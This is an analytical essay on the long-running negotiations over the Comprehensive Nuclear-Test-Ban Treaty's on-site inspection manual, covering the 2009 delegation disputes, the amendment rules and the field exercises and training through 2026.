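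Japan and Egypt also wanted to limit aftershock monitoring in the continuation period, the later part of an inspection. Japan would have allowed it case by case, and Egypt would have banned it. Coxhead answered that the treaty permits it, so the team leader should decide as a matter of strategy. The group adopted an American clarification of when to concentrate stations in one place, and deferred the alternative text and the rest of the paper to its next session.

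Delegations did settle one similar dispute, about marking the boundaries of the inspection area. Iran wanted the team and the inspected state to agree before anyone put up a marker. The Americans replied that safety or a particular technique might require one side to act alone before there was time to agree. The compromise requires the two sides to consult, which obliges the team to listen to the state but doesn't give the state a veto.

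### What the inspected state must do

In Kazakhstan the people playing the inspected state had not known some of its main duties. Coxhead therefore proposed a new paragraph listing eight steps for a state to take to support an inspection. The American delegation wanted the paragraph to begin with the state's right and obligation to enable the team to fulfil its mandate. China objected that this complicated matters, since most of the list was about logistics, and Iran agreed. Britain supported the American wording but, with Germany, wanted it in the chapter on support in the field. Russia and Britain wanted to separate what the treaty requires from what a state might do voluntarily.

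In the debate on seismic stations, Iran had wanted detail and the Americans had wanted general wording. This time Iran, along with China, wanted any list of the state's duties to stay broad, while the Americans kept adding to it. Governments apparently wanted precise rules for the other side and loose ones for themselves, depending on whether they expected to send inspectors or receive them. China may have had another reason to favour broad wording. In its report on a 30 April meeting of the five recognised nuclear powers, the US Mission in Vienna said China's delegate thought it more fitting for his country to work with that group. But he was still under instruction to join the consensus of the G77, a group of developing countries that includes Iran.

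In one addition, the Americans asked the state to limit its activities in or near the inspection area to avoid disturbing the team's measurements. The technical case is strong. On the scale Joswig uses, a minor quarry blast releases about a thousand times as much energy as a typical aftershock from a nuclear explosion. Iran objected that it was the team that had to limit disruption to the state, and it had a point. Paragraph 58 of the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires the team to cause the state "the least possible inconvenience". But the same sentence also requires the team to work in a timely and effective way, and the Americans cited the state's duty to make every reasonable effort to show its compliance. The sentence on limiting activities became a separate paragraph. An experiment could show how much traffic or blasting hides an aftershock, but not how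 long a state should close a mine or ground its aircraft.

The Americans also proposed that the state help the team and its equipment move into and out of the inspection area, as well as the country. Iran feared that equipment would move around its territory continuously, and Russia worried about conflicts with domestic law and with the treaty itself. The discussion then turned to access to individual sites, and so to managed access. Thirteen years earlier, the negotiators had not made managed access a separate item on the drafters' task list, and delegates were still unsure where in the manual the rules on it belonged. Coxhead wanted them in the chapter on general provisions, and the text stayed in brackets.

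Much of the rest concerned how demanding the wording should sound. Slovakia pointed out that a duty to prepare a base for the inspectors could mean anything from pointing to a field to constructing a building, and neither the treaty nor the draft defined "reasonable effort". Russia preferred "recommendations" to "guidance", which it found too much like an order. Coxhead promised to change the tone of the whole section to one of negotiation. This made the text easier to accept but less informative for a state that had not known its duties in 2008. CTBTO (2013) later examined the national measures that states need to fulfil their inspection duties.

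### Seventy-two hours to leave

The treaty requires inspectors to leave the country "as soon as possible" after their work. Iran wanted the manual to define this as 72 hours. Britain replied that the team had taken six days to leave Kazakhstan. The Americans added that the inspected state would also have only three days to finish everything it wanted to do after the inspection. The group put brackets into the paragraph and left the question open.

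The six-day figure was measured in only one case, a large exercise at a remote site. By Joswig's dates, taking down the seismic stations alone took from 17 to 19 September. With more aircraft or less equipment, a team could leave sooner. The exercise makes 72 hours look unrealistic for a full-scale inspection, but it doesn't establish how long a government should put up with a foreign team that has finished its work. A state in Iran's position would also reasonably ask who decides what "possible" means. Under the existing wording, the team would probably decide, at least at first.

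### What "certified" equipment is, and who may read its software

The inspected state may turn away equipment that lacks approval or certification, so its control at the border depends largely on what "approved" and "certified" mean.

Iran asked what "approved" equipment meant. The British expert chairing this discussion said it meant equipment approved by the Conference of the States Parties. Russia noted that there was also equipment listed in the mandate for a particular inspection, and equipment the inspected state had accepted for use, and wanted the text to specify which it meant.

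The meaning of "certified" was harder to agree on. The Americans argued that the secretariat certifies only that an instrument has been properly calibrated, maintained and protected, which is almost exactly what paragraph 38 of the Protocol provides. Later in the same discussion they described certification as confirming that the equipment meets the treaty's requirements, which sounds broader. Russia replied that certification is more than calibration, because one instrument can have several functions. It wanted common standards and a statement of what each item is for.

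The American reading is closer to the text, but a well-calibrated instrument can still record things unrelated to a nuclear explosion, and a government with secrets nearby will want to know what else it can do. Russia refused to accept changes reflecting the discussion, and Coxhead postponed the question. According to Sweeney, a workshop in May 2011 found that the aftershock system still had no certification criteria. The experts noted that future criteria would have to consider what the equipment can do, including any restrictions on its measurements, which is close to Russia's argument. Their draft specification for one camera required that users be able to switch off its built-in wireless links.

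The dispute continued with software. Russia insisted that the inspected state should have the source code for every program the team brought. Source code is the instructions as programmers write them, and someone reading it can look for hidden functions, such as one that stores measurements the team is not supposed to keep. The secretariat suggested a checksum instead, a short number that a computer calculates from a file. With a well-designed checksum, even a tiny change to the file almost certainly produces a different number. States would examine the equipment in advance and record the checksum. At the border, officials would calculate it again and compare the two numbers.

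A matching checksum shows that the program is the one states examined earlier, but it doesn't address Russia's concern, which was whether the program is harmless. Reading the source code isn't enough either, because officials still have to establish that the program on the instrument came from that code. The two proposals would work well together, with experts reading the code months ahead and border officials comparing checksums. Time is a strong reason to divide the work this way. After the inspection team arrives, the state normally has 36 hours to bring it to the inspection area, and China was already worried about how long the equipment checks would take.

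Britain and the United States favoured letting states get to know the equipment beforehand, and Britain cited the practice of the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban. Iran was particularly concerned about specialised instruments that states could not buy and examine. These positions left open who could read the code. At the 2011 workshop, two Iranian experts gave a talk that included equipment and software checks. The seismic experts there wanted an equipment list general enough that a minor update to an instrument's built-in software would not require new approval. Such an update would change the checksum, so someone would have to examine the software again or trust the secretariat that the change was harmless.

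### Secrets in the field data

The Americans sometimes wanted more restrictions. A small group, drawn mainly from the five recognised nuclear powers, met Coxhead and the secretariat to discuss a computer system for sorting inspection data. The secretariat wanted measurements to go into the system and then be sorted into the right category. American experts objected that someone had to check some data for secrets first. An instrument might also pick up something sensitive without the team noticing, and the inspected state might recognise it only after the data had entered the general system.

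The Protocol requires the team to return irrelevant material. Returning a photograph is straightforward, but returning a file is harder once several people have copied it. Russian experts doubted that the sorting would work at all. The secretariat's own aftershock specialist showed that his data did not really pass through the system. The group worked through several scenarios and found that sensitive data could reach the general system unless someone screened them beforehand.

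A British expert said that his country had studied the problem and expected only a few percent of an inspection's data to need the higher protection. An exercise could test that estimate, but a small share would not reassure a government if it included a measurement that revealed a weapon's design. The inspected state also decides what it considers secret, and could claim that more of the data was secret to slow the team down. The American and British experts agreed to prepare more scenarios.

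In a separate meeting with Coxhead, the Americans complained about the draft chapter on confidentiality, which set three levels of protection and gave inspectors access to data only on a need-to-know basis. The delegation feared that this would make the inspection team less effective and that states could abuse the levels of protection. Coxhead understood the argument but said that the working group had put a lot of work into the chapter. The United States was in effect asking for careful screening before data entered the system and few barriers afterwards. This makes sense for a country that could be on either side of an inspection, but screening takes time, and whoever does it can use it to withhold evidence.

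### Intelligence data and abusive requests

Iran wanted the Executive Council to vote on a state's own intelligence data before considering them in a request for an inspection. The Council would be able to use the data only if it agreed by consensus that they were relevant and that the state had obtained them properly.

Iran's proposal would have undone the 1996 compromise that lets states use their own data. Any single member of the Council could have excluded such data, including the suspected state itself if it had a seat. The American delegation answered that individual states had to judge the data and that the proposal did not belong in the manual. The cable records no agreed text.

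Iran's worry was still understandable. The treaty requires states to obtain their data in accordance with international law, but the clause the delegates discussed doesn't say who checks this. A country without satellites can do little to verify another country's images. Coxhead and Jepsen acknowledged that requests based mainly on national intelligence can be politically controversial, although they thought this was a bigger problem for other treaties. They argued that under the test ban, several monitoring stations in different countries would usually have detected the event, so nobody could easily invent it.

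Iran also wanted to let an inspected state stop an inspection by complaining to the Director-General that the request was frivolous or abusive. The Council would then punish the state that had made the request. The British delegation called this revolutionary because it bypassed the Council's power to end an inspection, and Germany said it would never support the text. The treaty already lets the Council penalise the requesting state if the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason. But once a team is at work, only a majority of the Council can stop it against its will. Letting a complaint stop the team directly would protect an innocent state better, but a guilty state would use it before trying anything else.

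### What a measurement could settle

Most of these disputes combine a question about instruments or logistics with one about who should give way. It helps to separate the two:

| Dispute | What a test or exercise could show | What would remain to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Time to analyse aftershock data | How many days analysts need in different regions | Very little |
| Distance between seismic stations | How far away a station can detect an aftershock | How many places the state must open |
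| Activity near the instruments | How much noise hides an aftershock | What the state must stop, and for how long |
| Departure | How long packing and transport take | How long the team may stay |
| Software | Whether a program has changed since states examined it | Who may read the source code |
| Screening of field data | How often sensitive data slip through | Who decides what is sensitive |
| Meaning of "certified" | Nothing | Which properties the secretariat must vouch for |
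| Intelligence data | Nothing | Who judges how a state obtained them |
| Complaints of abuse | Nothing | Who may stop an inspection |

Only the question of analysis time is close to purely factual. The secretariat had a figure for it, but the group still postponed the passage because it was in the same paper as the station distances and the team leader's powers. Better data from Kazakhstan could have settled some arguments, but most of the disputes would have remained, though narrower.

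The treaty's wording settled at least one argument. Iran proposed that inspectors who left the country during an inspection could not come back. The Americans pointed out that the Protocol requires multiple-entry visas, and Iran withdrew the proposal. Citing the treaty did not always resolve a dispute. When Iran wanted the team leader and the inspected state to agree on how many people could enter for drilling, Coxhead replied that the treaty deliberately set no limit. Iran said it would consult other delegations.

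### Detailed rules or inspectors' discretion

The argument for detailed rules is that they protect a state that has done nothing wrong. An earthquake near a military base can look suspicious, and Coxhead and Jepsen estimate that about 100 events a day remain for possible further investigation after the data centre's screening. They argue convincingly that an event would be hard to invent, but a hostile government could still use a real one as a pretext for requesting an inspection. Even when the request is proper, an inspector may take too much interest in the base once the team is in the country. Written limits give local officials rules to cite if they object, and they protect a weak state as much as a powerful one.

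The inspectors' inexperience is another argument for a detailed manual. The secretariat planned to raise the number of trained stand-in inspectors from 50 to 100. In their cable, the Americans noted that nearly all the nominees had no experience of nuclear matters or on-site inspection, yet they had asked others to trust the team's expertise. Someone who has never seen the traces of an underground explosion would benefit from a manual that specifies how many seismometers to take and where to put them.

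Detailed rules can also protect the inspectors. If the manual provides for 40 stations, a state that allows only 10 clearly breaches it, but if the number depends on local conditions, both sides can argue about it. The Americans recognised this for paperwork. They worried that if the manual did not specify report templates, an inspected state could object to whatever format the team used.

The case for discretion is that nobody knows in advance where an inspection will take place, and a distance that works on the Kazakh steppe may be wrong in mountains or beside a busy railway. Every precise instruction also gives an uncooperative state a possible reason to object. Even a failed objection causes delay, which helps a guilty state more than an innocent one because aftershocks and radioactive gases disappear in the meantime.

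Changing technology is another reason to keep details out of the manual. Sweeney records that by 2011, experts on radioactive gases considered the equipment specifications from the late 1990s largely obsolete, and the photography group thought it necessary to switch completely to digital cameras. If the manual had fixed the details in 1999, inspectors would have gone into the field with outdated instruments unless states had kept agreeing on revisions.

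Supporters of detailed rules rightly want to protect an innocent state from an intrusive team, and supporters of discretion rightly want to keep a violator from obstructing a competent one. The manual has to work in both cases, because nobody knows at the start of an inspection which kind of state is being inspected. The treaty already gives an innocent state considerable protection. An inspection needs the votes of 30 members, access is managed, and the state may accompany the team and examine its photographs and samples. These protections somewhat strengthen the case for letting the team decide matters such as where to put a seismometer. The case for discretion is weaker for the functions of instruments and the handling of data, because a mistake there can reveal a secret, and that cannot be undone.

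The secretariat has since put much of the practical detail in other documents. CTBTO's *On-site Inspection Procedures and Methodology* describes subsidiary manuals, standard procedures and work instructions that give inspectors detailed guidance in support of the draft manual. Inexperienced inspectors get their instructions from these documents, which the secretariat can revise when equipment changes. But a work instruction that the secretariat writes for its own staff is much less useful to a government that wanted a number in the manual so that it could hold the inspection team to it.

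## August 2009: disputes over how to finish and how to amend the manual

In August 2009 the delegations argued about how to finish the manual, as well as about seismic stations and source code. Coxhead presented a plan for what he called its third round of elaboration, another pass through the model text. According to the leaked American cable on the CTBTO session, a table assigned parts of the text to the group's next eight sessions. The plan set no dates, but at two sessions a year the group would not finish before 2013, even if nobody raised anything new.

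Delegations immediately raised new issues. Britain noted that the table left out multispectral imaging and active seismic surveys, in which inspectors send their own vibrations into the ground. Iran named six more gaps: compensation for the inspected state, abusive requests, managed access, the traces an explosion leaves, confidentiality, and general provisions. Japan supported the plan but wanted to be able to amend it later. Coxhead called the table "a living document". Stray page headers in Sweeney's workshop report carry the plan's document number with the suffix "Rev.4", so the plan had probably gone through four revisions by July 2011.

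### Targets and deadlines

The dispute over procedure began before the group had discussed any papers. Coxhead promised Argentina and China, whose experts were late, that they could still comment, but he would not go through every issue again for them. Iran objected that nothing was final until the Conference of the States Parties approved the manual, so the group could review any issue as needed.

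When Coxhead presented his plan, Iran rejected what the cable calls "artificial deadlines". It argued that the group needed time to absorb the lessons of the 2008 exercise and of any other events before the Conference first met. It also argued that states could introduce issues until then. Britain replied that nothing in the treaty prevented the group from finishing earlier, and that "targets are not deadlines". Iran still refused to let the session's report mention the plan. Coxhead answered that the paper was his own, so the group did not have to accept it, and that he could separate its annexes for later use.

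The British answer was clever diplomacy, but it removed most of the date's usefulness, because nothing happens when a group misses a target. Delegations likewise would endorse the secretariat's action plan for 2009 to 2013 only if its dates counted as targets. Iran wanted that plan to take account of the treaty's prospects of entering into force. This was a fair point about money, since nobody can carry out a real inspection before then. The delegations also had not agreed on a definition of "readiness", so it was hard to tell whether anyone was late.

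Iran was right that only the Conference can adopt the manual. But a group can still treat its own text as agreed and require a good reason to reopen it, which Iran's rule did not allow.

Keeping everything open until the end can help when the end is in sight, because a delegation can give way on departure times more easily if it can take the concession back when it gets nothing on photographs. Here the end was a Conference that still cannot meet. Iran, the United States, China, Egypt and Israel are among the countries whose ratifications are still missing, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). Under Iran's rule, each of these governments could keep the manual open by not ratifying the treaty. The cable has no evidence that Iran intended this, and Iran could have made the same argument if the treaty had been about to take effect.

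### Where to find more drafting time

At its previous session the group had promised to "intensify our efforts" on the manual, and the Americans asked what signatories had meant by that. Delegations had several ideas, and each had an opponent:

| Way to gain time | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops that draft text | Britain | Germany, Iran |
| Drafting on the experts' online platform | Iran | Germany |
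| Extra sessions of the working group | Germany, France, United States | Iran |

Iran accepted workshops for technical discussion but not for drafting. When Coxhead read out his proposed report on the session, Iran objected to the passages on workshops and on the need for more sessions, and proposed wording meant to prevent additional meetings. Britain suggested dropping the word "meeting" and asking only for more time. Japan wanted the group to "accelerate consideration". After the debate had taken up part of a short session, the Americans pointed out that the Commission sets the yearly schedule anyway, and offered wording that led Iran to withdraw its own.

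Delegations again debated the status of workshops when they discussed the *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-16*, which reviewed the Kazakhstan exercise. The workshop had only suggested priorities for the working group to consider. The United States, supported by Italy, argued that the group should adopt the workshop's recommendations because the group had sponsored it, unlike workshops organised by a single state. Iran said no recommendation should go into the manual before the group had considered it, and Brazil was willing to take note of workshop reports but not to endorse them. Vitaliy Shchukin, the task leader for the rest of the inspection work, acknowledged there was no consensus.

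A workshop is a different body from the working group, so this may not be the obstruction it looks like. At the May 2011 workshop that Sweeney describes, three groups of experts met at the same time, and participants chose which to attend. The summaries mostly reflect a consensus of the experts present. A government that sent one expert would have missed two of the three discussions. If the resulting text went straight into the manual, that government would have to object to wording it had played no part in writing.

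Extra sessions avoid this problem but require more travel and expert time from every delegation. Online drafting is inexpensive, but a delegate working from home can't take a colleague aside to find out what would satisfy the colleague's ministry. The cable doesn't give Germany's reasons for opposing online drafting.

The Americans said in this debate that the group was trying to write text for concepts on which there was no agreement. That point may matter more than the choice of meeting. The argument over "certified" equipment is an example. If delegations disagree about what the secretariat vouches for, they can redraft the sentence for years, and the same disagreement will return wherever the word appears. Sweeney gives some support for this, reporting that the 2011 workshop left parts of its equipment list incomplete, partly because experts still lacked an agreed concept of operations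 13 years after the first draft.

### How the rules add sessions

An invented example shows how these rules lengthen the work. Suppose the manual has 40 open issues and the group settles five per session. It then needs eight sessions, as in Coxhead's plan. Each row below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and adds one more:

| Assumption | Net progress per session | Sessions needed | Years at two a year |
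|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reopens or adds an issue | 5 issues | 8 | 4 |
| Delegations reopen one settled issue in five | 4 issues | 10 | 5 |
| Delegations add two new issues per session | 2 issues | 20 | 10 |
| Late experts cut the number settled from five to four | 1.2 issues | 34 | 17 |

Only the eight sessions and the two sessions a year come from the cable. The other numbers are made up, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Each rule causes more delay when the others already apply, because it reduces progress that is already slower. Losing one settled issue per session to late experts would have added two sessions to the original plan, but it adds 14 to the third row. If each session raised four new issues instead of two, the group would make no progress even if the experts arrived on time.

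In the same example, the third case would take 12 sessions instead of 20 if the group set a deadline and accepted no new issues after the fourth session. It would also take 12 sessions if prepared text from workshops allowed the group to settle seven issues per session instead of five.

The pace may have been slower than five issues per session. The cable, which covers only the first half of the session, does not show any of Coxhead's seven papers as completely settled, although the one on boundary marking came close. But issues vary in size, and a bargain between two delegations can settle a dozen at once.

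Reopening an issue is sometimes useful, because equipment specifications go out of date. But a slow process means more updating. Much of the effort at the 2011 workshop went into updating material that experts had not looked at for several years.

### Who may change the manual later

The group also discussed how states would amend the manual after the treaty enters into force. The Americans, who had proposed a text, called the discussion "relatively uncontentious" in their cable, though it ended with new brackets.

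Delegations distinguished "substantive" changes, defined as technical, from "administrative" ones, defined as editorial. Under these definitions, a new distance between seismic stations would be substantive and a corrected cross-reference administrative. Replacing "metres" with "kilometres" would be harder to classify, because it may correct a typing error but also changes what the team does. The Executive Council would decide which kind a proposed change was. Delegations also agreed that inspectors should hear about safety changes faster.

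Iran then demanded that a substantive change apply to a state only if that state affirmed it within a set period after the Council's decision. The Americans objected that inspectors might have to follow different procedures in different countries. The group put Iran's condition in brackets and left it for later.

The distinction between substantive and administrative changes matters mainly because of this condition. The Council must approve any change to the manual, and under the treaty text published by CTBTO, the secretariat must then promptly inform all parties. The Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of all its members, or 34 of 51. Iran wanted to add a step that the treaty does not contain.

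The extra step could be very awkward in practice. If the Council approved ten substantive changes over several years and each state accepted whichever it liked, there could be up to 1,024 different combinations. An inspection team with at most six days to reach the country would first have to check which one applied, and trainers could not prepare inspectors for a single set of procedures. A state planning a secret test could decline the changes that made detection easier. Other states might also end up with outdated rules, because silence would count as refusal and some small foreign ministries would never reply.

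Iran's demand still addresses a real concern. *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026) reports 179 ratifications. With the nine still missing, the treaty would have at least 188 parties, and 137 of them would have no seat on the Council at any given time. A state could accept one manual, and 34 other states could later change what inspectors may do on its territory. The usual reply, that the state accepted this possibility when it ratified the treaty, is true but does little to ease the concern.

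### The treaty's procedure for technical changes

Article VII of the treaty has its own way of handling small changes to the Protocol, and it deals with objections quite differently. The Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2019) gives the steps of this simplified procedure:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The Director-General sends the proposal to all parties and the Council | "promptly" |
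| The Director-General evaluates its consequences | 60 days after receiving it |
| The Council checks whether the change qualifies and recommends adoption or rejection | 90 days after receiving it |
| Parties acknowledge the recommendation | 10 days |
| Parties may object | 90 days after receiving the recommendation |
| An approved change takes effect for everyone | 180 days after the Director-General announces approval |

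The first two time limits overlap, so a change that nobody opposes takes about 360 days at most, plus the time needed to circulate documents. The Council should normally recommend that changes to monitoring stations take effect on notification, which shortens the total to about six months. The states directly affected must agree to such changes.

If a party objects, the Conference decides at its next session, if necessary by a two-thirds majority. The Conference normally meets once a year, so an objection can delay a change by up to a year. A single state can therefore make all the members consider a change, including whether it is technical. The result applies to everyone, and silence counts as consent. Iran's clause would have reversed both rules.

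The procedure covers the Protocol's parts on monitoring and confidence-building, as well as two annexes that list the stations and the criteria for screening events. It does not cover Part II, on inspections. An article-by-article analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) confirms that any change to Part II requires a formal amendment.

A formal amendment is very hard to get. At least 95 of the 188 parties would first have to support holding a special conference. At least 95 would then have to vote for the amendment, and every state that did so would have to ratify it before it took effect. FAS points out that a state can therefore block a change by voting no, or by voting yes and never ratifying. This makes the limit of 40 inspectors and the 36-hour limit for bringing them to the inspection area nearly impossible to change, even if an exercise shows that one of these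 limits is wrong.

According to FAS, these rules were also meant to avoid a "two-tiered" regime, in which an amendment binds some parties and not others. The Americans objected to Iran's clause for the same reason. The treaty's negotiators were evidently willing to make amendments nearly impossible rather than let the rules differ between states.

The word "technical" also has opposite effects in Article VII and in the delegations' definitions for the manual. A technical change to the monitoring rules qualifies for the quick procedure, but a technical change to the manual counts as substantive, and Iran wanted it to need each state's consent. The difference makes some sense, because moving a monitoring station affects few governments and requires the host government's agreement, while a new inspection method could affect any government.

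Because Part II is left out, inspection rules can change only through an amendment to the Protocol, which any party can block, or a change to the manual, which takes 34 votes in the Council. Monitoring rules also have a procedure in between, which lets a worried government take a technical change to the full Conference. Inspection rules have no comparable procedure, apart from the Conference's general power to oversee the Council. A government that wants a firm rule on access to source code, for example, therefore can't rely on the manual to preserve it.

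A cautious state has reason to hold out during the drafting, because it may not even have a vote on changes once the manual is in force. The Americans wanted a manual that could adapt to new equipment and experience. That should also make it less important to get every sentence right the first time, but it reassures only governments that expect to like the later changes.

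## 2010–2026: rehearsing inspections with a draft

Coxhead's August 2009 plan for finishing the model text was due to end in 2013. Delegations were still working on the text when Working Group B opened its 65th session in late August 2025, 32 sessions after Coxhead presented the plan.

The newest official account of the manual is the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026. It calls the manual a draft and says the secretariat continued to support signatories' efforts "to elaborate" it, so by this account the manual is neither agreed nor adopted. The chapter on inspections gives no completion date and no list of disputed passages.

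Drafting time is still short. In 2025 the group, chaired by Erlan Batyrbekov of Kazakhstan, met from 18 to 27 February and from 26 August to 5 September, a total of 17 working days. The inspection experts also needed those days for exercises, equipment and training.

Working Group B did change another procedure at its 65th session. The data centre in Vienna uses a program to sort signals from many stations into a first list of events, which analysts then correct. The group agreed to take that list from a newer machine-learning program called NET-VISA. In its report for 2022, CTBTO (2023) had described a trial on only 24 hours of data in which the new program led to 10 percent more events than the old one. The secretariat wanted a larger trial. Three years later the group's specialists went through six presentations and recommended the change. The data centre's operational manual is also a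 draft, in its seventh revision by 2022, but the centre's staff work under it every day. The change also gave nobody access to another government's territory.

### From Jordan to Namibia

The secretariat held its second Integrated Field Exercise in Jordan in late 2014. Before that, it used separate, smaller exercises to rehearse the launch of an inspection, the steps before fieldwork and the steps after it. Participants reviewed these at a workshop and recommended changes for the remaining exercises. Rehearsing the stages separately was a sensible response to the hurried ending in Kazakhstan, because inspectors can practise discussing their findings with the inspected state in a conference room without first searching 1,000 square kilometres of desert.

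After the exercise in Jordan, the secretariat updated its concepts, policies and procedures and invested heavily in software, equipment and buildings, according to CTBTO's *Build-Up Exercise 2024* (2025). It did not have to wait for a finished manual. The updated procedures were its own, so it could use them without delegations removing any brackets from the draft.

The next full-scale exercise took much longer to arrange. The pandemic forced the secretariat to cancel preparatory exercises. In January 2022, after consulting national experts, it published a new programme that was to end with a full-scale exercise in 2025. The Commission approved the programme that June, and two states offered to host. The secretariat set up a team to compare the offers on technical, safety, financial, legal and other grounds.

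The main rehearsal took place in Hungary from 16 June to 6 July 2024, in moderately mountainous terrain east of Budapest. CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Build-Up Exercise 2024 (BUE24)* lists 157 participants: 83 outside experts from 37 states and 74 secretariat staff. The inspection area covered about 300 square kilometres, less than a third of what the treaty allows, and the exercise focused on the continuation period. Experts reviewed the exercise at a workshop in Vienna from 30 September to 4 October. CTBTO's *Lessons learned to action* reports that the organisation's head argued there that only large exercises can validate inspectors, equipment, procedures and logistics.

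Sri Lanka, the planned host, told Working Group B in February 2025 that it could not hold the exercise. The secretariat returned to Namibia's 2022 offer and found the proposed area and facilities still suitable. In May the Commission told the secretariat to negotiate with Namibia, and in June a small delegation visited the country. In November Namibia's representative announced that his country would host the exercise in 2026.

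Twelve years passed between the second exercise and the third. The secretariat attributes the delays since 2020 to the pandemic and the change of host, and does not mention the unfinished manual as an obstacle. The Commission approved an exercise programme within six months of its publication, even though the Commission's member governments had not agreed on the procedures the exercises would rehearse.

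### One version for the exercise

The draft is awkward to teach because delegations can change it twice a year. For Namibia, the secretariat therefore picked one version to use. According to the annual report, this version "was kept unchanged" to make training and preparation easier, while the signatories continued to revise the draft itself.

The reason is clear from the number of people in training. By the end of 2025 the secretariat had 140 stand-in inspectors on its roster and another 96 in training, from 74 states in all. Its target in 2009 had been 100. In June 2025, 13 of them took a course on the reports the treaty requires and on negotiating with an inspected state. From October to December the secretariat suspended the full status of everyone on the roster until they had passed two timed tests. Such tests need right answers, which a sentence with four possible readings does not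 provide.

Freezing a draft for an exercise probably means choosing one wording wherever the text still has several, because a team in the field can follow only one. Whoever chooses is making a decision that the delegations have put off. Governments presumably tolerate this because the choice is temporary and nobody has to defend it at home.

The frozen version also goes out of date. If the secretariat fixed it at the beginning of 2025, before that year's courses, delegations had up to four more sessions to change the draft before the exercise started. Moving the exercise from 2025 to 2026 added two of them. The team in Namibia may therefore find a fault in a paragraph that the drafters have already rewritten, or confirm that a procedure works after the drafters have dropped it. Someone then has to compare the two versions before the drafters can use the finding.

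### The instructions underneath

The secretariat's own procedures and work instructions fill in the details of the draft manual. They are part of what CTBTO calls its quality-management system, the rules by which an organisation documents and checks its own work. They cover the work of both the inspection team and the staff who support it from Vienna.

Some of these documents deal with matters on which delegations got stuck in 2009. China worried then about how long the equipment checks on arrival would take. In November 2022 the secretariat brought together 28 experts, some of them from the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban, to discuss how to make these checks more efficient. It intended to use their recommendations in its own documents, which experts from signatory states would then consider in Working Group B. Its procedure for the point of entry and its work instruction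 for the final inspection report were already under review.

Data handling followed a similar course. In 2009 the Americans objected to a computer system that would take in measurements before anyone had checked them for secrets. The secretariat has since built GIMO, a map-based system in which the team plans its missions, stores its measurements and prepares its reports. In 2022 the secretariat approved a standard procedure for managing inspection data with GIMO, and in June of that year it held a meeting on ways to restrict what radiation instruments measure. Such restrictions are a technical response to Russia's complaint that a well-calibrated instrument can have more than one function. If an instrument cannot record the sensitive part of a signal, the two sides have less to argue about afterwards, although the inspected state still has to trust that the restriction works.

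In 2025 the secretariat gave authorised experts from signatory states direct access to the latest versions of all these documents. It also ran eight sessions at its training centre near Vienna in which 45 experts from 21 states handled the equipment. Britain and the United States had asked for something like this in 2009. Handling a gamma-ray detector for a few days helps officials who may later have to inspect one at an airport, although it doesn't reveal the detector's source code.

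The secretariat describes a meeting in Vienna from 4 to 6 November 2025 as the first effort to systematically compare the whole set of instructions with the draft manual. Ten experts from eight states carried out the review and suggested how to develop the instructions in the long term.

Such a comparison can reveal two kinds of gap. The manual may require something that no instruction covers, such as marking the boundary of the inspection area together with the inspected state, and inspectors would then have to improvise. Or an instruction may require something that the manual does not mention, which means that the secretariat has made a rule the states have not discussed. A government that is concerned about intrusive inspections will worry more about the second kind of gap.

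The late date is a little surprising, because the model text had existed since 2008 and the secretariat had been revising its instructions after courses and exercises. One can defend the delay, since comparing two sets of documents is tedious when both keep changing, but it meant that the organisation prepared for years without a complete check that its instructions matched the text governments were negotiating. Ten people can do this comparison well, but they cannot speak for the other 179 states that had signed by then, so their suggestions carry no more authority than those of the workshops whose status delegations disputed in 2009.

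### What a real inspected state would have accepted

With a frozen draft and a set of instructions, the secretariat can train a team, equip it, send it into a desert for six weeks and measure how long each step takes. For most of an inspector's daily work, a good work instruction is probably more useful than any paragraph diplomats negotiate.

The arrangement has a weakness that an exercise tends to hide. In an exercise both sides have accepted the rules before they start, since the people playing the inspected state come to help test them. A real inspected state may have voted against the inspection or spent years objecting to the procedures. The documents would give the team very different support:

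| Document | Who decides on its content | What an inspected state would have accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty and Protocol | The parties, by formal amendment | All of it, by ratifying |
| Manual, once adopted | The Conference at first, later the Executive Council | A text approved under the treaty's rules |
| Draft frozen for an exercise | Delegations, then the secretariat for the exercise | Nothing, outside the exercise |
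| Quality-management documents | The secretariat | Nothing, though its experts may have read them |

Suppose a team leader wants to put 40 seismic stations into the inspection area and the local official allows 15. In Namibia, the leader can point to the exercise version of the manual. In a real inspection without an adopted manual, the leader could show the official a work instruction, but the official could dismiss it as an internal paper from an office in Vienna. The leader could still cite the Protocol and record the refusal in the final report, but they would be arguing about what is reasonable while the aftershocks died away, which a manual is meant to prevent.

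The treaty also refers to the manual in places where an internal document cannot stand in for it, such as the provision on training. CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Training* quotes the requirement that every inspector receive relevant training and adds that the secretariat must provide it under procedures set out in the manual. The stand-in inspectors have trained under a programme that the secretariat designed and tested itself. The secretariat reasonably expects this programme to serve as the model once the treaty is in force, but the Conference could decide otherwise.

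The secretariat published its first comprehensive draft of the equipment list in 2021, 25 years after the resolution that asked for it. The draft covers the inspection techniques named in the Protocol except drilling. Experts discussed it during part of October and a week of November 2022. Under the British reading from 2009, only the Conference can approve equipment, so none of the seismometers the secretariat has been using is approved yet.

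Repeated exercises may still gradually make the secretariat's choices harder to change. Once several hundred people have learned a procedure and the software is built around it, a delegation that wants a different one has to explain why the organisation should retrain those people and rebuild the software. This could help the drafters finish, since working practice is easier to write down than a theory of how an inspection might go. It could also make a suspicious government more resistant. Iran, which was wary of workshop recommendations in 2009, would have at least as much reason to object to text based on training courses.

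### Fewer ratifications and less money

Adoption of the manual moved further away in these years. Russia revoked its ratification of the treaty in 2023, which raised the number of missing ratifications among the 44 required states from eight to nine. Russia presented this as restoring parity with the United States, which has never ratified. Gungor counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications by August 2026. Tonga, the latest state to join, signed and ratified in July 2026, but it is not one of the 44, so its ratification does not bring entry into force any closer.

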